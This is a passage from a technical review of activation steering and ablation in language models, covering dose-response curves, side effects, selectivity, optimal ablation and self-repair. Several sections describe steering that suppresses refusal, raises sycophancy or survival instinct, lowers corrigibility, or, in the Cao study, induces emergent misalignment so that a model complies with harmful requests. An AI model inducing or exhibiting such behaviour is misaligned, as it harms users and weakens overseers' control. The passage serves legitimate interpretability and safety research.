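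Other studies place the usable range lower still. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* uses a relative strength of about 0.15 and treats about 0.04 as too weak to matter. It reports no collapse at its highest dose, which works out to about 0.34. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers the mood of fiction about a storm at sea, testing eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. High doses in the middle layers had the strongest effects but also reduced coherence. Stormy text was harder to calm than calm text was to make stormy, so the dose needed also depends on what the model has already written.

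*Same recipe, different curves*, a small independent study by bamdad, found two different response curves at the upper end of the range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of a vector for formal language peaked at a relative strength of about 0.055, then reversed as the text degenerated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect kept rising until the text lost coherence, and the last coherent dose was 0.197. An experimenter looking for a peak inside the usable range would therefore not find one in Llama. Bamdad attributes the difference to the models' architecture, but the study used only one vector per concept in each model, so the vectors themselves could also be responsible.

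A flat curve can result from a noisy steering vector, so the vector needs checking before anyone concludes that a model has no usable range. In the same study, formality steering had almost no effect in Mistral-7B. When bamdad recomputed the vector from different subsets of the data, the cosines between the versions were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. The vector was mostly noise, so the experiment could not show whether Mistral resists formality steering.

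Comparing models by raw coefficient can reverse their apparent order of robustness. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Llama and Mistral failed completely at extreme positive coefficients, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed usable over a wider range. In bamdad's study, Qwen was the more fragile model. These findings may be compatible, because activation vectors in Qwen 2.5 can be many times longer than in Llama, which makes the same coefficient a smaller relative dose. Mistral also failed at −6 but was safe at every coefficient tested from −2.5 to 2.5, so its collapse point on the negative side lies somewhere in the untested range between −6 and −2.5. Coarse sweeps often leave the collapse point uncertain in this way.

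### A response that appears only at middle doses

Some responses, like the self-corrections described in the previous section, occur only at middle doses. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude models can report a change to their own activations. They computed a vector for each of 50 words by taking the model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. They told the model that a "thought" might have been injected, added one of the vectors to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

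A trial succeeded only if the model replied coherently, and reported an injected thought and identified the concept before otherwise mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, around two-thirds of the way through the network. Trials at strengths of 2 and 4 succeeded most often. At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing unusual. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply, and at even higher strengths the text was often garbled.

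The rise and fall results partly from the scoring method. At high doses, the injected concept appeared more and more often in replies, so a measure of word frequency would have kept rising while the success rate fell. The 20% figure is for the best layer and strength, and an average over all settings would be lower.

The controls in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggest that injecting a concept vector does more than make a model likelier to say yes. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, and at strength 2 the vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials, so a vector's direction matters as well as its size. *Mechanisms of Introspective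 Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, again found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts.

### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

The best dose varies from prompt to prompt, so finding it normally means generating and judging many full replies. In the theory of steering strength described earlier, most tokens' probabilities also peak at a dose that depends on the context, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to the prompt.

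In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the start of a reply reveals how it will turn out. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to adopting a persona, on 50 prompts and at up to 45 strengths. A judge model sorted the 1.4 million replies into three groups: understeered, where the concept did not show; successful; and oversteered, where the reply did not answer the prompt coherently. As strength increased, understeering became steadily rarer and oversteering steadily more common, while success rose and then fell.

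Success rates over the whole experiment were 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures include doses that were far too weak or too strong, so they understate how often steering works at a well-chosen dose. The width of the usable range also varied widely. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model straight from no effect to incoherence.

To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues generate the first few tokens with steering on, then run the same tokens through the model with steering off. Because the text is identical, any difference between the activations comes from the steering. A classifier receives measurements of this difference, such as its length and its cosine with the steering vector, at several layers and at up to six tokens. The direction of the difference was more informative than its length, and the first two tokens accounted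 for over three-quarters of the classifier's feature importance.

The classifier recognised 87% to 93% of the over-steered replies, so collapse can be clearly detected early. It was worse at telling success from under-steering, labelling 20% to 37% of successful replies as under-steered, so the lower end of the range is harder to detect. With ordinary steering vectors, its macro-F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the three outcomes equal weight) was about 0.8 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. The score was lower with vectors taken from trained classifiers.

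Fan and colleagues used these predictions to search for a working strength. They ranked all the strengths for each prompt, generated full replies for up to 20 of the most promising, and stopped at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, with about 11% of the generated tokens. The classifier narrows down the candidates but does not reliably identify the right strength on the first try, so a judge still has to check each full reply.

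Simpler measurements may not be enough to predict whether steering will work on an individual reply. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a steering direction separates the texts used to build it, as the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their spread. This separation was a good guide to where to steer, since trying only the three layers with the best separation recovered a median of 97% of the achievable gain on multiple-choice questions, and 90% to 100% in free text. Predicting success on single examples from how far along the steering direction the activation lay worked on multiple-choice questions when the groups were well separated, but was inconsistent in free text. Fan and colleagues may have done better because they had many measurements per reply instead of one position, though their largest model had only three billion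 parameters.

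## Off-target effects and how they grow with dose

A steered model can still write fluent text after it has become worse at arithmetic, more likely to flatter or less likely to refuse. These off-target effects often begin at doses well below those that cause collapse, and a judge who reads only the replies to the target prompts will miss them. Steering can weaken general abilities such as recalling facts, and it can also change behaviours with no obvious link to the target, or related behaviours whose directions overlap with the target's.

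### Measuring side effects

To measure a loss of ability, the experimenter runs a benchmark with and without steering on the same questions and compares the answers one by one. If steering corrects 5% of the answers and makes another 5% wrong, average accuracy stays the same even though one answer in ten has changed. Perplexity on ordinary text can detect smaller losses because it scores every token.

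Tests for effects on unrelated behaviours should be chosen in advance, since an experimenter who tests only where side effects seem likely can't tell how common they are. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out when averaged. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* therefore takes the absolute value of each vector's social bias score before averaging over vectors, so that a vector that pushes answers towards stereotypes doesn't offset one that pushes them away. Opposite biases on different questions under the same vector can still cancel. For related behaviours, the experimenter can calculate the cosine between their directions, then steer along one direction and measure the other behaviour.

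Some measures of harm improve when the model breaks. A model that writes gibberish gives no dangerous instructions, so its rate of harmful replies falls to zero. Researchers therefore need to plot each side effect separately over the full range of doses, alongside a curve for coherence.

### Comparing interventions at equal target effect

At the same coefficient, one vector may do more harm than another simply because all its effects are larger. It is fairer to compare the harm each does when both produce the same target effect. To do this, the experimenter plots the target effect on one axis and the side effect on the other, with one point per dose. Since neither axis shows dose, methods whose coefficients aren't comparable can be plotted on the same graph.

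*Does Steering Break Your Model?* does this for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning (further training) as baselines. Three methods happened to have nearly the same target effect on the smaller model. One puts a fixed instruction in the prompt. Another, HyperSteer, uses a trained network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. The third, S-PSR, is the single-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which adapts the coefficient to each token. All scores run from 0 to 2.

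| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

For the same gain, S-PSR reduced relevance about twice as much as the instruction did, and fluency about twenty times as much. An ordinary difference-of-averages vector reduced relevance almost as much as the instruction did (0.27) but produced less than half the gain (0.31).

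A single number can summarise such a comparison. The selectivity ratio is

selectivity = (dose that causes a set amount of harm) / (dose that gives half the target effect).

The ratio of the dose that causes off-target effects to the dose that produces the intended effect resembles the therapeutic index in pharmacology, which divides a toxic dose by an effective one. Because both doses are in the same unit, the ratio is the same whether the experimenter uses raw coefficients or relative strengths.

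In an invented example, vectors A and B can each bring a topic into at most 80% of replies, with a Hill coefficient of 2. The harm level is set at a loss of 3 percentage points on a knowledge test, and the loss grows with the square of the dose. Doses are given as relative strengths.

| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Dose for half the target effect | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Dose that costs 3 points | 0.15 | 0.60 |
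| Selectivity ratio | 1.5 | 3 |
| Target effect at a dose of 0.10 | 40% | 16% |
| Loss when 60% of replies show the topic | 4 points | 1 point |

Vector A reaches 60% at a dose of 0.17 and vector B at 0.35, but at those doses A does four times as much damage. A comparison at a dose of 0.10 would favour A because it is more potent. A is the better choice only if the dose is limited, which it rarely is in a neural network.

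The ratio depends on the chosen harm, so a vector can be selective for knowledge but not for refusal. It also uses half of each vector's own maximum effect, so a vector that never gets the topic into more than 10% of replies could have an excellent ratio and still be useless. The maximum effect should therefore be reported with the ratio.

### The frontier between behaviour and capability

Raj approached the same trade-off by first fixing the acceptable harm and then asking how far steering could go. The study covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each question has two possible answers, and the response is the probability of the one that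 shows the behaviour.

Raj chose the layer based only on the model's behaviour, first scanning every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1, then testing nine layers around the best one at nine coefficients from −2 to 2. The chosen layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen.

Every coefficient at that layer was then tested on three capability benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. A coefficient met an accuracy-loss limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −1, −3 or −5 points, respectively, on all three benchmarks. The frontier is the largest behavioural gain within each limit. Each frontier covers only the layer already chosen, so better trade-offs may exist at other layers, where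 a slightly smaller gain might come with a smaller loss of accuracy.

A setting passed if, on new questions, the behaviour still changed as intended and scores on all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limits. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero dose | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
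| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, so nearly all the failures were on capability. These small doses may still have done little damage, because a dose that causes no true loss can fail the test. Suppose a dose makes 2% of answers newly right and 2% newly wrong. With 1,500 questions, the confidence interval extends about 1 point either side of the measured change, so the dose would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on one benchmark alone. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget is sensitive to sample size.

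MMLU often limited the dose in Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often did in the other three models. Anyone who checked only one of these benchmarks would have accepted doses that failed on the other.

Performance outside the three benchmarks got worse. At the 3-point settings, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the loss was clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions, but the average is stronger evidence. Relative strength predicted the damage on ordinary text well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 overall and between 0.56 and 0.91 within each model. For GSM8K, the correlation was 0.57.

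Another failure appeared only when the models wrote open-ended replies. Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Both settings had met the 3-point budget on the questions used to select them, but multiple-choice tests can't detect replies that run on too long.

### Spillover into related behaviours

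Raj also steered along each of the seven behaviours at a relative strength of 0.20 while measuring the other six, at seven depths in each model. Across the 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two directions had a correlation of 0.29 with the change in the measured behaviour. Using only their sizes and ignoring the signs, the correlation was 0.04. Overlap between directions therefore weakly predicts which way a related behaviour will move and barely predicts how far, so the effect has to be measured directly.

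The average movement was largest about 42% of the way through the network, at 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the best layers for steering lie in the same region. A layer chosen for its strong target effect may therefore also produce strong spillover. These results come from a single dose, so they don't show whether spillover grows faster or slower than the target effect.

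Behaviours that share a name do not always change together. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared a model's refusal of harmful requests with its refusal of harmless requests when told to refuse everything. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, removing one direction was enough to suppress the refusal of harmful requests, but even five directions did not reliably control the refusal of harmless ones. Removing three or more also began to make Qwen's replies incoherent.

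A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may become harmful on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran it and the original model on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference in activations to get a steering vector. They then added this vector to the original model and gave it 313 harmful requests unrelated to the training examples.

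With the vector added at the first 16 layers, one of 313 answers was both coherent and harmful at a strength of 1. The share rose to 8.6% at 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5 as the answers became incoherent. Mean coherence, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 94 at a strength of 1, 26 at 3 and 4 at 5. At a strength of 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and 40 of them (63%) were harmful. Testing only a strength of 5 and counting harmful answers would have made the vector look harmless.

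In the main experiment, Cao and colleagues added the vector at layers 22 to 25 with a strength of 3. The steered model's answers were coherent and harmful 23.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model on the same requests. They conclude that steering is generally more severe than fine-tuning, but they did not compare equal doses. A strength of 1 adds the average shift that fine-tuning caused at a layer, and each layer's shift already includes the shifts from earlier layers. Adding three times that shift at four layers in a row could therefore amount to about twelve times the original, though only on the prompt and the first three generated tokens. The margin is also small compared with the variation within the study, since what appears to be the same setting scored 33.6% in another test.

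The control was a vector built in the same way from fine-tuning on secure code. It produced no harmful answers, and the text stayed coherent. This shows that the result depends on the vector, but the two vectors had the same coefficient and may have differed in length, so part of the difference in results could come from dose. The test measures compliance with harmful requests, but emergent misalignment in the original sense includes harmful answers to innocent questions, which a model can give while still refusing harmful requests.

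Spillover can also be useful. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, after which 40.7% of its answers were misaligned. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model reduced that share to 21–24%.

### Comparisons across many behaviours

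The size of the side effects also depends on the steering target. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, at coefficients from 1 to 20. A judge model scored the outputs from 0 to 100 on trait expression, coherence and relevance. For most targets, the trait score peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Some formatting traits kept improving at higher coefficients, and impersonations of public figures lost quality early.

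| Target | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge an impersonation needs. Even where the trait scores were close, steering may have made responses less relevant and coherent than prompting did. Over all trials, relevance averaged 44 with steering and around 80 with prompts, while coherence averaged 49 with steering and 88 with prompts. The study doesn't report these averages at equal trait scores, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain at a well-chosen dose. It also didn't test whether steering towards one of the 50 targets affected any of the others.

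The SteeringSafety benchmark tests for unintended changes across nine kinds of safety-related behaviour. Herbster and colleagues report that it often found them alongside the intended change, but that it did not test whether the text was coherent.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a broader set of eleven side-effect measures, including knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, fluency, bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, and needless refusal. The benchmark divides each loss by the range of its scale and averages the eleven results. The average loss generally grew with steering strength. On both models, any activation steering method that had a larger target effect than a written prompt also had larger side effects. Some steering methods did reach target effects that the prompt couldn't, so they remain useful when the target effect matters more than the side effects.

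An average like this can hide a large loss in one area. Losing half of all mathematics marks with no other change would raise the average by only 0.045, less than half the 0.12 recorded for one of the strongest methods on the larger model. Broken text also lowers the rate of harmful replies, so a collapsing model improves on that measure while getting worse on the others.

Weak steering sometimes improved off-target scores. These gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector, so they aren't a general effect of small disturbances. The earlier correction to the cross-entropy theorem allows for this, because it adds a term that changes sign with the dose.

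Side effects can also grow at a fixed dose when the prompts change. The benchmark set each method's strength using English prompts, then tested the same strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the target effect usually changed little, but the loss of relevance grew for 11 of 13 methods and the loss of fluency for 9. With HyperSteer, the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72.

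### Selective steering

One response to all this is that side effects come from steering everything, and that a method which acts only where needed would avoid most of them. Herbster and colleagues tested this by telling Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest in some conversations and dismissive in others, then steering it back towards honesty or compassion. Uniform steering added the same vector to every token. Two selective methods used a classifier trained on the model's activations and changed only tokens on the wrong side of its boundary. If ρ is the token's position along the steering direction and m is the boundary, then for ρ < m

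target method: ρ becomes s, and mirror method: ρ becomes ρ + 2α(m − ρ),

where s is a fixed value on the good side. The target method moves every selected token to the same place. The mirror method moves a token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so borderline tokens hardly change.

Before steering, honesty averaged 24 out of 100 and compassion 25. MMLU accuracy without steering was 82.2%.

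| Goal | Method | Trait score | Coherence | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Uniform | 75 | 89 | 13 |
| Honesty | Target | 77 | 87 | 16 |
| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | 89 | 3 |
| Compassion | Uniform | 78 | 87 | 7 |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 91 | 4 |
| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 95 | under 1 |

The compassion results support selective steering, since the target method lost about half as much accuracy as uniform steering for nearly the same trait score. The honesty results are mixed. The target method matched uniform steering on honesty but lost slightly more on MMLU, while the mirror method lost far less but was less effective. A fair test would lower the uniform dose until honesty was 62 and then compare the losses. The honesty gap was even larger on Qwen3.6-27B, where uniform steering scored 80, the target method 66 and the mirror method 54.

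Herbster and colleagues traced the target method's loss to the position of the boundary between honest and dishonest text. In Llama, ordinary exam questions fall near this boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method steered text that needed no correction. The dose made this worse because, at the chosen setting, s was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies, far outside the range of the classifier's training data.

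Selective steering had a clearer advantage in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassionate replies, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform steering but stayed stable with the mirror method.

These methods preserve ability mainly by not intervening on unrelated text. Their MMLU scores therefore largely reflect how often the classifier acts on text it should leave alone, and give little information about the damage when it acts correctly. When the target concept belongs in every reply, the method has to intervene in every reply. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested that case with Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token method and found that it still did no better than a written prompt on side effects. A dose-response curve for a selective method should therefore include the share of tokens changed on target and unrelated prompts,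 along with the average size of the change.

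## Ablation as a dose, and the appearance of self-repair

A transformer has no "off" setting for a component, so ablation replaces the component's original value with another. The distance between the two values varies with the method, the component and the prompt. Researchers usually report only which component they ablated, without a measure of strength like the coefficient they report for steering. The choice of replacement changes how important a component seems. It may also help to explain self-repair, in which other components appear to make up for the missing one.

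### What each method inserts

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge late in training, splits a head's output into its average over a set of prompts and the current prompt's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that writes the same useful vector on every prompt will therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. Resample ablation replaces the current deviation with the deviation from another prompt.

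The table below compares the methods for an invented neuron whose activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 over a dataset. The typical change is the root mean square of the change over inputs.

| Method | Inserted value | Typical change | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.1 | Later layers treat zero as "no information" |
| Mean | 5 | 1.0 | Later layers treat the average as neutral |
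| Resample | The neuron's value on a random input | 1.4 | The borrowed information does no harm of its own |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the output least | Depends on the model | The least harmful constant is the fairest stand-in for absence |

Resampling changes the activation more than mean ablation does because it removes one deviation from the mean and inserts another, independent one. For this neuron, zero ablation is about five times as strong as mean ablation, although a paper might describe both as removing the neuron.

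### Optimal ablation

The last method in the table comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which describes two ways an ablation can harm the output. When a prompt mentions Mary and John and breaks off just as Mary is handing someone an apple, GPT-2 small completes it with "John". If an experimenter replaces a head's output with its output on a prompt about Alice, later layers lose some information about John, which Li and Janson call deletion, and receive false information about Alice, which they call spoofing. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing can make the model treat one prompt as another, or leave it with a contradictory mixture of information that did not occur in training.

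To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with a constant a*, chosen to minimise the average loss

E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. By definition, no other constant has a lower average loss. A random replacement can't do better either, provided it doesn't depend on x, because its loss is an average over constants that are each at least as harmful as a*. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation therefore can't come from missing information about x, since a* contains none.

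They tested every attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2 small on prompts like the one above. For comparison, they patched in activations from the same prompt with different names, a method they call counterfactual ablation.

| Method | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
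| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation thus gives about nine times the importance that optimal ablation does, resampling between five and six times, and mean ablation three times. Most of the importance that the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing. The methods differ less in how they rank components than in how much importance they assign, though zero ablation again differs most from the others.

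The method also changed how good circuits appeared. A circuit is a small set of components and connections meant to account for a behaviour, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under optimal ablation, an automatic search found circuits of the same size with only 29% less loss than the handmade one. Under the other methods, it found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss. The handmade circuit therefore looks nearly optimal or rather poor depending on the values the experimenter substitutes in the components outside it.

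Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can miss the effect of components that supply information shared by all the prompts of a task. The constant contains no information about the individual prompt, but it can contain this shared information. Every prompt in this test calls for a name, so a head that only indicated that a name comes next would score close to zero. The constant also has to be refitted for each task and each set of ablated components, which rules out search methods that try thousands of candidate circuits one after another.

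### Which conclusions survive a change of method

Some later studies discuss optimal ablation but don't use it. *Thinking Sparks!*, for example, leaves it for future work and uses zero ablation, because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

Comparisons of zero and mean ablation suggest that the choice of method changes the sizes of effects more than the ranking of components. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 small ranked first among 24 groups of components for recalling facts under zero ablation, mean ablation, and replacement with activations from another prompt, but the sizes of the effects depended on the method.

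Li and Subramani (2026) ran a larger test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asking whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They used six tasks, from addition to science questions, and five models with up to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

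Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent but not specific. In the median case, 88.6% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were less consistent, with a median overlap of 3.9%, but more specific, because ablating a task's own circuit did much more damage than ablating another's.

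The overlap figures come from the estimated effects and don't depend on any ablation. The damage figures do, so Li and Subramani repeated those experiments with mean ablation. Necessity in the table is the extra accuracy lost from ablating the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and make-up, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the loss from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

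| Measure | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, heads and blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Necessity, neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, heads and blocks | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

Both findings hold. Accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons. Individual results changed more than the averages. With a second way of estimating effects, the necessity of neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in another. The comparison did not include resample or optimal ablation, and it measured accuracy, which can miss differences that would appear in log-probability.

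Ablation methods are much less likely to agree in this way when the experimenter keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports similar scores for removing a circuit's components under zero, mean and resample ablation (81%, 74% and 75%). Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases under zero ablation, but in only 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling. The 33% figure is misleading because some components outside the circuit push against the prediction, and zeroing them can leave the right token with a higher logit than in the intact model.

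### Early evidence of self-repair

Components that push against a prediction also make the effect of removing a single part harder to interpret. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output and noticed that other heads began to copy it instead. They called these backup heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They compared a layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the top token's logit, with the total change in that logit when they replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts. They expected the total change to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. The total change was usually smaller. A later attention layer added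 more to the logit than before, and late feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. When they ablated a middle layer, these responses together offset about 70% of the drop. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused such compensation, but this model was trained without it.

McGrath and colleagues described two simple networks in which removing a component has no effect on the output. In one, a later component always subtracts exactly what the first one adds, so removing the first also ends the subtraction. They call this erasure. In the other, the later component does nothing until the first is removed, and then takes over. They call only this second case self-repair.

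*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. The paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

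Part of it involves no component taking over at all. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If s is the old divisor over the new one,

change in logit = (s − 1) · (original logit) + s · (change in direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and s is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. The amount depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, s was above 1 on every token under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66%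 under resampling.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and a researcher who expected it to fall by 1 would count the other 0.7 as repair.

### Ablation on a contrast scale

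Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this last mechanism accounts for most of what looks like self-repair. To test the idea, they needed a scale on which different ablations can be compared. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one. If a component's activation is a(x) on the current prompt and a(x′) on its partner, then

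m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x),

and setting the activation to any value v amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, at λ = −1 it takes its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two values and no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, with an average of 5 over the dataset. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4.

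| Intervention | Inserted value | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The neuron's own value | 1 | 1 |
| Swap with the partner | The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | 2 |

On the true statement, mean ablation removes only half of the signal, while zero ablation more than reverses it. On the false statement, zero ablation doubles the signal it was meant to remove, because 0 is further from 6 than 2 is. An average over both statements would combine opposite interventions that share a name.

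Resampling has a different problem, which is that almost no individual run is neutral even though the average is. A value borrowed from another true statement gives a λ near 1, which changes almost nothing, and one from a false statement gives a λ near −1, which is a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues found that the variance of λ under resampling was 1.35 to 2.48, depending on the neuron. Mean ablation was also neutral on average, but on some pairs λ was as far as 5.1 from zero.

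Such extreme values are easy to misread, because λ measures the change in units of the pair's own contrast. If a neuron's values on a pair are 5.2 and 4.8 and its average is 4, mean-ablating it on the first prompt gives a λ of −5, even though the activation moves by only 1.2, to a value that may be quite common on other prompts. A large λ means that the intervention overshoots the difference between these two prompts, but doesn't by itself show that the activation is abnormal.

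### The nested intervention and the linear law

The main experiments used a true-or-false task in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The response was the average logit of words such as "true" minus that of words such as "false", with the sign set so that a positive number favours the correct verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of this margin (53% to 57%).

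They then looked at how later components respond when the core's signal weakens. They held the core at a dose λ on both prompts of a pair. With the core still held there, they replaced a later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt. The resulting fall in the margin is E, the component's contribution at dose λ. The component supports the correct verdict if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative. The core's own effect on the margin cancels out because its dose is the same before and after the replacement.

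Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the results were close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ shows how the contribution depends on the core's signal, and "own" is the part of the contribution that comes from elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has a fitted own of −0.393 and a fitted γ of −0.398. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 with the core at its midpoint, and its contribution is almost zero under full reversal. A researcher who had only ablated the core would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.4 and might call it a backup, although it was only opposing the verdict less.

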